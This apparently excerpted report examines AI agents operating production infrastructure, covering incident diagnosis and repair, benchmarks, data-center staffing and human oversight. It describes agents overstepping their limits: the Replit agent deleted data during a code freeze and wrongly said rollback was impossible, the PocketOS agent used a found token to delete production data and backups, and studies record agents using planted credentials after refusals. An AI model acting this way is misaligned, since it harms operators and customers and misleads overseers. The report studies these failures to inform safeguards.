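Datadog's agent mostly stops at diagnosis. Tai writes in *Introducing Bits AI SRE, your AI on-call teammate* that it starts as soon as an alert fires, reads the team's written instructions and past investigations, and forms several possible explanations. It marks each one as validated, invalidated or inconclusive. Tai says the agent replaces more than 30 minutes of manual work, but doesn't describe a test behind that figure. At launch, code fixes and one-click actions such as creating a ticket were in private preview.

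Amazon has also started selling a separate check on agents' actions. ITWeb's *AWS creates gateway to 'trust' AI agents* reports that AWS Greenlight, announced in December 2026, uses mathematical logic to prove that an agent follows its rules. AWS chief executive Matt Garman argued that small errors add up. If an agent makes a mistake in 0.1% of its steps, the chance that it completes 1,000 steps without one is $0.999^{1000}$, or about 37% (he said 35%). This figure is pessimistic for repair agents, which can notice and correct some mistakes.

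Like Actus, Greenlight puts a check that isn't a language model between the agent and its action. The two may catch different problems, because Actus checks current conditions such as spare capacity, while Greenlight checks actions against rules. Customers write those rules in ordinary language, or Greenlight drafts them from company documents and the agent's past behaviour. A proof can show that the agent follows the formal version of a rule, but someone still has to check that the formal version means what the customer intended.

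### Why a correct diagnosis isn't a safe repair

A wrong diagnosis wastes an engineer's time, whereas a wrong repair can cause a second outage. This changes how accurate an agent has to be. If a correct answer saves $G$ minutes and a wrong one costs $L$ minutes, using the agent pays off on average when the probability $p$ of a correct answer satisfies

$$p > \frac{L}{G + L}$$

Suppose a correct hypothesis from the agent saves the engineer 15 minutes and a wrong one wastes 10. The agent is worth using if it is right more than 40% of the time. If it makes repairs itself, and a correct repair ends the outage 25 minutes sooner while a wrong one adds four hours, it has to be right more than about 91% of the time. The same model, with the same diagnostic accuracy, could therefore be very useful at L1 and do serious harm at L3.

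An agent can investigate many possible causes at once because reading data barely affects the system. Repairs are harder to run in parallel. If an agent restarts a database and moves traffic at the same time and the errors stop, it is unclear which action worked.

Even a correct diagnosis can lead to a bad repair. In the payment example, the new release caused the failures, but if 30 other changes have gone out since then, restoring the previous release would remove them too, perhaps including a security patch. Papapanagiotou and colleagues call this the "Intervening Pull Request Problem" and expect it to become more common as AI writes more code. They prefer to switch off only the faulty code with a feature flag, or to have AI write a small patch quickly. A flag works only if developers added one beforehand, and engineers have little time to test a quick patch.

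Conversely, a repair can work without a diagnosis. Moving the region's traffic elsewhere would stop the failed payments even if nobody knew about the release. But an agent can mistake a temporary fix for a permanent one. Suppose a program slowly uses up its memory and crashes every six hours. A restart clears the alert, and an agent that checks 20 minutes later will consider the incident resolved. The restart also erases the memory's contents, which might have shown engineers what was filling it.

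Researchers have built public tests that treat diagnosis and repair separately. *AIOpsLab*, from a team led by Microsoft researchers, injects faults into small online services and has separate tasks for detecting, locating, explaining and repairing them. *OpenRCA* tests only diagnosis. The model receives recorded data from 335 real software failures and must identify details such as when each failure began, which component caused it and why. *ITBench*, from IBM, covers diagnosis and repair in a running test system.

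In the first published results, from early 2025, the best model solved about 11% of the *OpenRCA* cases, and agents resolved about 14% of the reliability scenarios in *ITBench*. The models tested were from 2024, so the scores are a poor measure of current agents.

Higher scores on such tests wouldn't show whether an agent is ready for L3. A test system has no real customers, and usually no colleagues making other changes at the same time. If the test checks only whether the service is healthy at the end, an agent could pass by restarting every component in turn, which on a real payment service would interrupt the payments that were still working. A test of safe repair would also need to count the requests that failed while the agent worked, any data it lost, and the times it acted when it should have called an engineer.

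## Outages involving AI agents with production access

The best evidence of the damage an agent's mistake can do comes from companies that let agents work on live systems. Four cases between July 2025 and April 2026 have enough published detail to compare. In three, an agent deleted a small company's live database. The fourth happened at Amazon, which denies that its AI tool was at fault.

### Replit's agent and the code freeze

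Replit runs a platform where an AI agent builds software for users. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, who founded the software business community SaaStr, spent nine days with the agent building a front end for a database of business contacts, according to the blog post *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos*. He then declared a code freeze, and he had repeatedly told the agent to change nothing without permission. But the agent was developing on the same database that the live app used, and its commands deleted the data.

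Lemkin found the loss himself when he returned to the project. The agent told him that a rollback wouldn't work. Fortune (2025) reports that he recovered the data anyway, and he posted on 18 July that the rollback had worked. The Stack noted that Replit's quick-start guide already described a rollback that covered database changes. A user who believed the agent might have given up on data that could be recovered.

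Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, wrote that the deletion was "unacceptable and should never be possible". The company began separating development and production databases automatically, improved its rollback system and built a planning-only mode that lets users work with the agent without risking live code.

### Amazon's Kiro and the 13-hour interruption

Kiro is an AI coding tool that AWS launched in July 2025. The Financial Times, in *Tech giant blames ‘user error, not AI error’ for incident in December* (2026), reported that engineers had let Kiro make changes to a live AWS system in mid-December. Four unnamed people said the tool chose to "delete and recreate the environment". For 13 hours, customers could not use a service for exploring their AWS costs. Employees said that the company's AI tools had the same permissions as the engineers who ran them, and that nobody had asked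 a second person to approve the changes, as is normally required.

Amazon published a rebuttal the next day. It blamed "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls", and said the event affected one service in one of its 39 regions and led to no customer inquiries. It had told the Financial Times that Kiro asks for authorisation by default, but that this engineer had broader permissions than expected.

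Amazon and the unnamed employees agree that an engineer had too much access and that AI tools were in use, though Amazon called the use of AI tools a coincidence. They mainly disagree about whether the agent's choice counts as a cause. TechTarget's *AWS Kiro 'user error' reflects common AI coding review gap* notes that Amazon neither confirmed nor denied that the agent had deleted an environment, so that claim still depends on the employees. Neither account covers who noticed the fault or how engineers restored the service.

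Amazon and the newspaper also disagree about a second incident. The newspaper's sources said that an older Amazon tool, Q Developer, was involved in an earlier outage. Amazon first told the newspaper that user error was the cause "in both instances" and that the second had not affected a customer-facing AWS service. In its later rebuttal, Amazon called the claim that a second event had affected AWS "entirely false". Both of Amazon's statements could be true if the second event affected only the company's internal systems.

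Amazon's changes included staff training and mandatory peer review for production access. The Stack noted that Amazon hadn't specified who counts as a peer, or whether the rule covers access by an agent. The Financial Times' *Amazon holds engineering meeting following AI-related outages* later quoted engineers who said job cuts had left their units with more urgent incidents each day, which Amazon disputes. If the engineers are right, the new rule adds review work for teams that already have less time.

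### DataTalks.Club and PocketOS

In February 2026 the coding agent Claude Code was moving infrastructure for DataTalks.Club, an online community for people who work with data. It used Terraform, a tool that creates and removes cloud resources and tracks the ones it manages in a state file. *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database* (Kaya, Bozoğlan and Gündoğdu, 2026) reports that the agent ran `terraform destroy` with an outdated state file. This deleted the production database on Amazon Web Services (AWS), along with its automatic snapshots. The data was recovered a day later from another snapshot that AWS support held internally.

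PocketOS, which makes software for car rental companies, lost its database on 24 April 2026. An agent in the Cursor code editor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was working in staging, a copy of the system for testing. When a credential didn't match, the agent looked for a workaround and found an access token in an unrelated file. Techzine's *AI agent deleted production environment after acting autonomously* reports that PocketOS had intended the token for a limited function, but that it gave broad powers at Railway, the company's cloud provider. The agent made one request, which took nine seconds and deleted the storage volume that held both the production database and its backups.

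Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* reports that rental companies couldn't find the records of customers arriving to collect their cars. IBTimes UK's *Startup Says AI Agent Went Rogue, Deleted Database, and Broke Live Systems* reports that the outage lasted more than 30 hours. PocketOS first restored a backup that was months old, and Techzine reports that the company couldn't fully recover the data from those months. According to Kaya and colleagues, Railway recovered the data from its own backups, so the press reports may describe an earlier stage of the recovery. Railway also changed its interface so that deletions no longer take effect immediately.

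Reports even differ on what the agent was asked to do. Business Today's *It took 9 seconds* (2026) describes routine infrastructure work and a misread instruction to "clean up unused resources". If that is right, someone asked for a deletion and the agent chose the wrong target. When the company questioned it, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. That explanation is weak evidence because a language model wrote it after the event, and it may not describe what led to the choice.

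PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, blamed the industry for connecting agents to live systems faster than it builds safeguards. Others replied that user error couldn't be ruled out.

### What failed in each case

| Case | The agent's reported mistake | What its access allowed | What restored the data or service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replit | It changed the database during a freeze, then gave wrong advice about recovery | Development work reached the live database | The platform's rollback |
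| AWS | It chose to delete and rebuild a live environment, which Amazon hasn't confirmed | Broader changes than Amazon expected | Not published |
| DataTalks.Club | It relied on an outdated state file | Deleting the database and its snapshots | A snapshot that AWS support held |
| PocketOS | It used a token it had found and guessed what a deletion would affect | Deleting the live volume and its backups | An old backup, then Railway's own copies |

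At least three of the four also lacked a working approval step. Replit's freeze was an instruction that nothing enforced, the AWS change had no second approver, and Railway's interface carried out the deletion without requiring confirmation. Kaya and colleagues note that in the three database cases, instructions didn't stop the agent and the data survived in a layer it couldn't reach. But in July 2026 the Russian news site SecurityLab reported that Claude Opus 5 had mistaken a live database for a test one and destroyed it, and that the backups had restored only part of the data.

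At PocketOS, nobody could have stepped in during the nine seconds. Staff can limit that kind of damage only beforehand, by narrowing permissions, keeping backups separate, or delaying deletions, as Railway now does. Google's control layer works on the same principle.

### Would a person or a script have done the same?

Amazon argued that "the same issue could occur with any developer tool" or with manual action. The damage in all four cases could have occurred in those ways. Railway would have deleted the volume for anyone who sent that request with that token, and `terraform destroy` has the same effect whoever runs it.

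An AI agent, a person and a script with the same access aren't equally likely to make the same mistake. The DataTalks.Club deletion could most easily have happened without AI, since an outdated state file can also lead a person or a script to delete the wrong thing. At Replit, a script that reset the shared database would have wiped it even during the code freeze, while a contractor who knew about the freeze would probably have asked first. At PocketOS, a simple script would have stopped at the credential error, because nobody would have programmed it to look for another token. A person could have looked for one, but would have had longer than nine seconds to reconsider. Outsiders can't make this comparison for AWS, because Amazon hasn't published what the engineers were trying to fix or why rebuilding the environment might have seemed reasonable.

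Agents can also cause more outages by making more changes. If one production change in 10,000 is destructive, an engineer who makes 1,000 changes a year causes one such outage every ten years. An agent with the same error rate that makes 10,000 changes a year causes one every year. Amazon told the Financial Times that it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools, but it published no figures, and an equal error rate would not rule out more outages.

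Kaya and colleagues tried to measure how much the model matters compared with the database. They gave six small open-weight models ordinary tasks with hidden hazards, such as a request to clean up staging, on nine database systems with default permissions, and counted the trials that ended in a permanent loss of protected data. The share ranged from 3.0% to 16.8% depending on the model, and from 0% to 15% depending on the database. Apache Cassandra had no such losses because it saves a snapshot by default before it drops or empties a table. The percentages are a poor guide to current products because more than half of the losses involved only a backup copy of one table, and the models were far weaker than those in the four cases. The comparison still suggests that choosing a database with a good undo function can matter about as much as choosing a better model.

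In a separate test without any model, the researchers ran 22 scripted mistakes against four database systems. Each vendor's minimum recommended backup setup undid every loss of protected rows. The researchers also planted an administrator's credential in a table and gave the agents restricted permissions. The agents used the credential in 24 of 4,032 trials, mostly after the database had refused a request, which resembles what happened at PocketOS. One model accounted for 20 of the 24.

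### Rebuilding the incidents

Wang, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Replication of Agentic Security Events*, tested the explanations in incident reports by rebuilding the incidents offline. For the Replit incident, they wrote a small project that was under a code freeze and had a test suite that erased and recreated a table in the production database. The agent had to fix a broken search function, and if it ran the tests to check its fix, it wiped the live records. A control version was identical except that the tests used a temporary database. Current models wiped the records in about half of the sessions with the original version and in none of the 15 control sessions.

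Across 108 such replications, five models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek caused the reported harm in 18% to 33% of sessions, against at most 1% in the controls. The control rate is low partly by design, because the team checked that even an agent told to act recklessly did no harm there. Access alone doesn't cause the damage, since the models avoided the harm in most sessions, but models released long after the Replit case still make this kind of mistake.

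Some of the agents' apparent bad judgement may come from missing information. Wang and colleagues added a warning after each tool output that named the hazard and its consequence, for example that the tests would erase the production database. The warning reduced harm to 2% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, while harm stayed between 83% and 98% with a note of the same length that didn't mention the hazard. But a company has to know about a hazard before it can write the warning, and one that knows its tests use the live database could run the tests on a separate one instead.

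When the agent had to ask a user for confirmation, none of the five models caused harm. The user was simulated and approved only what the task required, and a tired engineer may be less reliable. Neither research team tested people on the same tasks, so the experiments can't show whether an engineer would have done better than the agent.

### Why press reports can't give a failure rate

A failure rate can't be calculated from published data because nobody publishes the number of attempts, and the count of failures is also unreliable. Wang and colleagues had to correct 76 of the 253 incident records they collected, and two contradicted their own sources. In one, a headline blamed an AI agent for deleting a season of a Swedish television show, but the broadcaster investigated and blamed human error.

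People sometimes wrongly blame outages on AI agents. In November 2026, failures hit Microsoft's email service, several banks and the US National Security Agency within days, and social media users blamed cyberattacks and rogue AI. Entrepreneur's *A Wave of Tech Outages Hit 450 Million People in 6 Days* reports that the affected organisations denied any hack and that most of the failures followed upgrades that went wrong. *'A failure of implementation'* (Forlini, 2026) reports that AI still played a part, because models were finding security flaws so quickly that staff rushed out fixes they hadn't fully tested. A US senator's office linked botched patches to the bank and agency outages.

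Other events are never recorded as incidents. *The Vulnerability With No CVE* (2026) describes a team whose coding agents ran without approval for each command, on machines that held credentials for production. Two of the agents deleted tables in production systems, but the company recorded no security incident because both were scratch tables that a developer had just made and meant to rebuild. With a different task, the same setup could have led to an incident like the one at Replit. Reports lean towards severe cases because events that do little harm often go unrecorded, which may explain why *What Breaks When LLMs Code?* (2026) rates nearly 60% of 547 reported failures as high or critical.

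Successes are at least as hard to count, because companies choose which ones to publish. Somarouthu (2026), in *How We Learned to Trust an AI Agent to Triage Production Incidents*, describes one from the Kiro team. At 2:33 on a Sunday morning, an alarm fired because a model's replies were stalling. An agent posted a diagnosis in under 14 minutes, and the engineer on call then decided what to do. Almost 97% of the agent's tool calls only read data, and the team can require approval for the rest. The agent runs on Kiro, whose serving system the team maintains, so this is another case of AI helping to run infrastructure it depends on.

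Even a reliable rise in incidents would not show whether the risk per task had changed. Wang and colleagues found 13 eligible incidents without an attacker in 2025 and 77 in the first ten months of 2026, which is about seven times the 2025 rate. If companies also gave agents seven times as much work, the risk per task stayed the same, and if they gave them twenty times as much, it fell. Companies whose agents send every change through one control layer, as Google's do, could count both the attempts and the failures.

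## The work that still needs people

Software can restart a service or undo a bad release, but someone has to go to the machine when a chip, a cable or a pump breaks. Data centers employ few people for this work relative to what the sites cost, and operators have trouble hiring them.

### How many people a site employs

AI data centers typically employ between 15 and 300 people, according to an analysis by Data Centre Geeks cited in Information Age's *Meta's robots threaten data centre jobs*. In that analysis, a large, efficient site creates one permanent job for every US$33 million invested. Meta's US$50 billion Hyperion site in Louisiana should create 7,500 jobs during construction but only 1,000 permanent ones, or one for every US$50 million.

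Information Age attributes Hyperion's low job figure partly to automation. That seems doubtful, because the robots it mentions are mostly still being tested. A simpler explanation is that much of the money buys chips, and expensive chips need about as many technicians as cheap ones. Forecasts also depend on who makes them, since developers who want public support have a reason to promise more jobs. For an A$32 billion site in Queensland, the Data Centre Geeks ratio gives about 700 jobs, while the developers promise 1,400, plus 2,100 indirect ones.

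The Uptime Institute, which studies and certifies data centers, surveyed more than 800 owners and operators in April and May 2026. Donnellan, Lawrence and colleagues (2026), in *Uptime Institute Global Data Center Survey 2026*, report that 53% had difficulty finding qualified candidates, up from 46% a year earlier, and that 28% had lost staff to competitors. The share reporting a shortage of electrical skills rose from 25% in 2023 to 38%. They attribute this to growing demand and the retirement of experienced staff. Hale (2026), in *US data center firms are struggling to fill technician vacancies*, reports that US firms advertise about half of their technician jobs for over a month.

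None of this shows how much work AI has taken over. If automation lets each technician look after twice as many servers and the operator triples its servers, it needs 50% more technicians even though the automation worked. Total headcounts at chipmakers and cloud companies are even harder to interpret, because they combine the people who run equipment with those who design and sell products. Technicians per megawatt, tracked over several years at similar sites, would be a better measure.

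The technician shortage makes it harder to return work from AI systems to people. An operator that let its technicians go couldn't quickly hire replacements, because half of its competitors are also looking.

### What operators would let AI do

Uptime also asked which operational decisions respondents would let an adequately trained AI make.

| Decision | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Analysing sensor data and ranking alarms | 73% | 71% |
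| Predicting when equipment needs maintenance | 70% | 65% |
| Writing operating procedures | 55% | 55% |
| Controlling equipment, such as cooling setpoints | 35% | 31% |
| Arranging staff and shifts | 21% | 24% |
| Changing the configuration of equipment | 14% | 16% |
| None of these | 6% | 9% |

Operators trust AI much less once it can act on the equipment. Fewer than a third of those surveyed would let it choose setpoints even within ranges fixed by people, as Google's software has done since 2018. But the question was hypothetical and didn't specify a type of AI, so some respondents may have had a chatbot in mind and others a cooling controller. About three-quarters of the sites had no rack drawing 30 kW or more, so the survey describes ordinary data centers better than AI sites.

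What people would allow AI to do also differs from what it does. Donnellan and colleagues write that few operators have experience with AI built for data centers, and that those who do are slow to share results because they fear giving away an advantage. Google doesn't give a total number of incidents to compare with AI Operator's thousands, so readers can't calculate AI Operator's share.

A published figure for the share of work that software handles would need a careful definition. Suppose software clears 950 of a site's 1,000 monthly alarms without help, and technicians spend 400 hours a month on the other 50. Software handles 95% of the alarms, but the site still needs two or three full-time technicians for the rest.

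### The repairs and deliveries

| Work | What people do | What covers the gap until then |
|---|---|---|
| Failed servers | Disconnect power, network and coolant, swap in a spare, test it | Spare servers already running |
| Faulty network cables | Clean or replace the cable or its connector | Other routes through the network |
| Coolant leaks | Find the leak, replace the part, dry the equipment, refill the loop | Nothing for the affected rack, which stays off |
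| Generators | Run test starts, replace starter batteries and filters, check the fuel | Grid power, or other generators |
| Switchgear (the breakers and switches that route power) | Inspect connections, test breakers, replace worn parts | A second power path, if the site has one |
| Cooling water | Clean filters, add treatment chemicals | A gradual loss of cooling capacity |
| Deliveries | Receive diesel and spare parts; in fabs, also gases and chemicals | Stock on site |

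Backup equipment adds maintenance work. If staff test each generator once a month, the Project Rainier site, with 238 planned generators, needs about eight tests a day. Skipping the tests causes no visible harm until the grid fails.

Neglect is most dangerous in the power system. In Uptime's survey, 56% of respondents who named the cause of their latest serious incident said it was power. In a separate Uptime survey of power-related outages, 39% involved the uninterruptible power supply (the batteries that carry a site until its generators start), 34% a transfer switch and 28% a generator. All three are meant to protect the site when its normal supply fails.

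### Robots, by stage

Meta has the best-documented program, mainly because WIRED interviewed current and former workers. TechRepublic's *Meta Tests Robot Technicians* (2026) and Bai's *Meta prova i robot nei data center* (2026) summarise that reporting.

| Stage | Robot | Job |
|---|---|---|
| Routine use | Meta's self-driving machines | Moving heavy racks, tracking inventory |
| Routine use | A finger-like device at some Meta sites | Pressing a power button when a remote operator asks |
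| Pilot | Two-armed Watney robots at Meta's Iowa site, since June 2025 | Swapping network cables |
| Pilot | A Kinova arm at Meta | Switching servers off and on |
| Pilot | ABB machines at Meta's Ohio site | Reseating components that have come loose |
| Announced | Humanoid robots at Hyperscale Data's Michigan site | Mainly training and data collection |

The robots in routine use do simple jobs, and some still struggle. Meta's inventory robots have trouble with corners and cables, and their grayscale cameras can't distinguish a green warning light from a red one. Workers sometimes have to move them between buildings. The Watney robots being piloted are slower than technicians and work under supervision. Meta has acknowledged internally that robots can't yet handle the dense cabling of NVIDIA's GB300 racks, the kind AI sites are now installing.

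The widely repeated 80% figure comes from one Meta technician, who told WIRED that a successful cable-swapping robot could take over up to 80% of the workload in some roles. The headline of TechRadar's *Meta is testing robot arms inside data centers* turned this into "up to 80% of human workload". Nobody has measured the figure, and it doesn't cover electricians or the people who maintain cooling equipment. Meta says it needs more skilled workers and has started programs to train thousands of them a year in electrical, mechanical and plumbing trades.

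Hyperscale Data's plan is at an earlier stage. ServerNews' *Hyperscale Data откроет «школу» для роботов-гуманоидов в собственном ЦОД* reports that the company is buying 143 humanoid robots for $13.4 million, or about $94,000 each. The first 30 will go to a laboratory where they will learn alongside people. Helen Oleynikova, who runs the robotics company Exclaim, told WIRED that the field has had "a lot of pilots and demos, but no provable working solution."

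If the robots improve, they could change how data centers are designed as well as the jobs in them. Paul Golding of the chipmaker Analog Devices told WIRED that customers want humanoid robots partly because the robots would let them run their data centers hotter and in the dark. Technicians could not easily return to a building designed that way, so its operator would depend on the robots much as a site with warmer water depends on its cooling controller.

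### What a training run recovers from by itself

The best measurements of automatic recovery come from large training runs. Their chips wait for one another at every step, so one failure can stop the whole job until software restarts it from a checkpoint.

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's paper on a family of language models, covers 54 days of training on about 16,000 GPUs. Meta counted 466 interruptions, about one every 2.8 hours. It had planned 47 of them for maintenance and changes to the run, and the rest were unexpected. Only three of the 466 needed significant manual work, and automation handled the others. The job spent more than 90% of the time on useful training, so it lost less than 130 hours in total, or under 17 minutes per interruption on average.

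These figures describe the training job, not the hardware. Software restarted the training on machines that still worked, but people had to repair or replace the broken ones. The paper doesn't report how many parts Meta replaced. *LLM360 K2* (2025) shows the division of labour more clearly, on a smaller run of 480 GPUs. The team kept four spare servers in addition to the 60 in use, and hardware failed almost every week. Each time, the team replaced the failed server with a spare and relaunched the job.

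Meta's recovery also doesn't appear to have involved AI. The paper describes timeouts, recorded traces and tools that helped engineers find slow chips. Even a simple scheduler can automate part of recovery. The *Salamandra Technical Report* (2025) says a new job had to be submitted by hand after every error, but notes that standard cluster software can queue the next job in advance.

Meta's table of causes lists 148 interruptions from faulty GPUs, which is 35% of the 419 total but is misprinted as 30.1%. Correcting this raises the share caused by GPU problems of all kinds from 58.7% to 64%, or 268 interruptions.

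According to *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026), ByteDance has reported a newer run in which its ByteRobust system kept a job on 9,600 GPUs doing useful work 97% of the time for three months. The same passage attributes 38,236 explicit failures to that period, which would be one every three and a half minutes. A single job could hardly restart that often and lose only 3% of its time, so the count probably covers other jobs or includes several alerts for each fault. ByteRobust also detected 5,948 failures that produced no error message. It found them by looking for sudden jumps in the training measurements, so some faults had already disturbed the training before it noticed them.

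*L4* (2025), a study of failed training jobs, found that 89.9% of cases needed detailed manual analysis of the logs. This seems to contradict Meta's result, but the two probably describe different things. Meta counted every interruption, including those that a restart fixed without any diagnosis, while *L4* examined how engineers diagnosed failures. The jobs in *L4* were also much smaller, averaging 941 chips, and ran on a platform where users submit their own work, so a job with a mistake in its code would fail again after every restart.

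### How long a site could run without staff

Suppose everyone left a site with 16,384 GPUs, and nobody could fix it remotely either. The estimate below rests on these assumptions:

- The grid, the water supply and the network connection keep working.
- The site has 2,048 servers with eight GPUs each, and 137 spares, the same proportion as in the K2 run.
- Hardware fails at Meta's rate, and each failure puts one server out of use until someone repairs it. Counting only "faulty GPU" interruptions gives 2.7 servers a day, and counting all GPU problems gives 5.
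- Software moves jobs to spare servers by itself.

**A single large training run** would stop first. Meta's run needed significant manual work about once every 18 days. If such problems occur at random, the chance of getting through $t$ days without one is

$$P = e^{-t/18}$$

This gives 68% for one week and 46% for two. With only three events, the true average time between them could plausibly be anywhere from 6 days to almost 90. If problems grow in proportion to the number of GPUs, a job on 100,000 of them would need help about every three days.

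If engineers could still work remotely, the number of spare servers would set the limit. At 2.7 to 5 failures a day, 137 spares would last four to seven weeks. Some systems fail much more often. *TrainMover* (2024) cites a mean time to failure of 7.9 hours for a job on 1,024 GPUs, a failure rate per GPU about five times Meta's. At that rate, the spares would last five to ten days.

**A service that answers users' requests** would last longer, because each request needs only a few machines and the rest can keep working when one breaks. Once the spares ran out, the site would lose 4 to 7% of its servers a month. Failures in shared equipment are the greater danger. If a hall needs ten coolant units and has eleven, and each fails about once every two years, then on average the first failure comes after about 66 days and does no harm. The second comes about 73 days later, and the hall can no longer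 cool all its racks. Staff would normally have repaired the first unit long before then. A leak could shut down a rack or a whole row much sooner, and the affected racks would stay off.

Power problems are harder to predict. EconoTimes' *Fluke Survey Finds 78% of Data Center Operators Faced Power Issues* reports that 78% of operators had a power-system problem in the previous year, ranging from a serious near-miss or a delay to downtime. If such problems occur at a steady rate, an operator has about a 12% chance of one in any month and a 32% chance in three months. The figure could overstate the risk to one site, since an operator may run several. Fluke, which commissioned the survey, also sells electrical test equipment. But an unstaffed site would have nobody there to keep a near-miss from becoming an outage.

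Steady grid power is the most fragile assumption. If the grid fails, batteries power the site for minutes until the generators take over, provided they start. With two days of diesel and no deliveries, the site shuts down on the third day.

An empty site would also avoid some outages, because nobody would be there to make mistakes when changing settings or releasing software. In Uptime's survey, 89% of respondents who had suffered an impactful incident said better management, processes or configuration could have prevented it.

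Together, these imply that a very large training run would probably stop within days, and one the size of Meta's within about two weeks. A service for users could probably continue for one to three months with shrinking capacity, if the grid held. Individual servers would fail on the first day, but a training run would continue until the first fault that software couldn't work around. The service would most likely end because of a fault in the power system or a second failure in cooling equipment that had already lost its spare.

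## What makes a human override work

A human override depends on whether staff can keep a service running without its software. They have to notice the fault, reach the controls, and have both time to act and a fallback. No published test seems to cover all four conditions at a site where AI does part of the work. The best evidence comes from hospitals, coding tools and two large outages, at Facebook and Amazon.

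### Noticing that the AI is wrong

People who work with an automated adviser tend to accept its advice and overlook evidence against it, which psychologists call automation bias. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in medical diagnosis, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Very experienced readers gave the right rating 82% of the time when the suggestion was correct and 46% when it was wrong. For inexperienced readers, the figure fell from 80% to 20%. The product was simulated and made far more errors than systems in clinical use, so the size of the effect in hospitals is unknown.

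A missing warning can mislead people too. In a smaller study, ten breast-screening readers found a median of 71% of certain cancers when working alone, but only 39% when they used an AI system that failed to flag those cancers. Training may not prevent this kind of error. In another experiment, wrong advice from a language model made physicians' reasoning less accurate, even though all 44 had completed a 20-hour course on AI. The experiment had no untrained group for comparison, so it can't show whether the course helped.

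An on-call engineer is in a similar position when Google's incident tool suggests one likely cause. Google measured a 10% average cut in mitigation time, but responses could still have been slower when the suggestion was wrong.

Reviewers can't see some faults by looking at one case at a time. Hundreds of US hospitals used a model that warned of sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. An outside evaluation later found that it caught only a third of cases and that 88% of its alerts were false. Sánchez points out that clinicians saw the alerts one patient at a time and couldn't judge the overall pattern. Similarly, an engineer who reviews single repairs would struggle to tell whether an agent restarts the wrong service in 2% of incidents or 10%, so someone has to count the errors across many incidents.

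Watching the system more closely is not enough either. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) cites experiments in which even highly motivated people could not keep their attention for more than about half an hour on a display where little happened. The system therefore needs an alarm, and somebody has to notice if the alarm fails. Good control can also hide a developing fault. Suppose a cooling pipe slowly clogs and the controller compensates by opening its valve to 50%, then 70%, then 90%. The temperature holds steady until the valve is fully open, and then it climbs because the controller cannot open the valve any further. An alarm that tracked the valve as well as the temperature would have given staff weeks of warning.

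Google's approach is to show engineers how an agent reached its conclusion. Papapanagiotou and colleagues want agents to log the signals they used, the causes they considered, their reasons for choosing an action and their confidence. Engineers can check such a log, but a persuasive explanation can make a wrong answer more convincing. Sánchez makes this point about explanations that software computes after a medical prediction, which only approximate how the model reached it. An agent's log differs because the agent writes its reasoning before it acts, but the text still comes from the model that may have made the mistake. Engineers can put more trust in records that ordinary code produces, such as the control layer's log of what the agent did.

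### Losing the tools and the doors

On 4 October 2021 Facebook's services disappeared from the internet during routine maintenance. Facebook (2021) explained that a command meant to measure spare capacity on its backbone, the private network between its data centers, had disconnected the whole network. A checking tool should have blocked the command but had a bug.

The fault then spread to DNS, which translates names such as facebook.com into the numerical addresses of servers. Facebook's DNS servers withdraw from the internet when they can't reach the company's data centers, because that usually means their own connection is faulty. With the backbone down, they all withdrew at once, although they were still working.

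During Facebook's October 2021 outage, engineers lost both their normal route into the data centers and the out-of-band route, a separate connection meant for when the main network fails. The loss of DNS also broke many of the internal tools they would have used to investigate. Facebook sent engineers to the buildings, but strict security slowed their entry, and the routers were hard to modify even with physical access. Snopes' *What Caused the October 2021 Facebook Outage?* (2021) adds that employees couldn't get into their offices because their digital badges had stopped working. Facebook's account doesn't mention badges, and it isn't clear whether the badge failure delayed the repair.

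Facebook judged the security worth the slower recovery. Companies that let agents work on production systems will face the same trade-off, because the obvious response to an incident like the one at PocketOS is to tighten access. A rule that keeps agents away from a control panel could also keep out an engineer in an emergency. Google's agents have their own identities, so Google should be able to lock them all out without locking out staff. That works only while the systems that check identities are running, and a network failure like Facebook's could disable those as well.

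### Approvals that become routine

Some failures happen too fast for a person to intervene, such as a rack that overheats in under two minutes. Where there is time, companies often ask someone to approve each action. The most detailed figures on how well this works come from coding agents. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of the agent's requests for permission. That figure alone doesn't prove carelessness, since most requests are for harmless commands that a careful reviewer would also approve.

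Anthropic ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers in which the text of one permission request changed to a clearly dangerous command partway through a coding session. The testers refused it in 143 cases (13.6%). Anthropic also gave the same commands to its classifier, a model that checks each action before it runs, and the classifier blocked 937 (89.0%). The testers caught six of the 116 commands that the classifier missed, so adding human review to the classifier would have raised the total only to 89.6%.

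The testers also got worse as sessions went on, refusing about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more requests. An engineer who approves an agent's repairs during a long outage could tire in the same way.

Anthropic published these results to justify replacing approvals with the classifier as the default, so it had an interest in the outcome. The testers had none of their own work at risk in the test environment, and they might have read more carefully if the commands had threatened their employer's database. On the other hand, they knew someone was evaluating them, which usually makes people more careful. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves.

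People seem to engage more with larger decisions. Users rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented for approval, compared with 3% of single requests. Some of those rejections were probably unrelated to safety, since a user may have wanted a different feature. But given the gap, one approval of a whole repair plan would probably get more thought than 50 approvals of its steps.

Many users have already stopped approving steps. In June 2026, 25% of interactive Claude Code sessions started in a mode that skips permission checks. The Decoder reported on an earlier Anthropic study, which found that new users approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions and that the share rose with experience. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* reports that experienced users also interrupted the agent more often during complex tasks, though The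 Decoder describes the increase as small. Interrupting may be a better use of attention than approving, but the user has to notice the problem in time, and an agent can delete a database in seconds.

### When the automation couldn't repair itself

Amazon Web Services (AWS) had a long outage in its Northern Virginia region on 19 and 20 October 2025. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* traces it to the software that updates DNS records for DynamoDB, a database service that many other AWS services depend on. One program, the Planner, regularly writes a new list of server addresses, and three independent copies of another program, the Enactor, apply the latest list.

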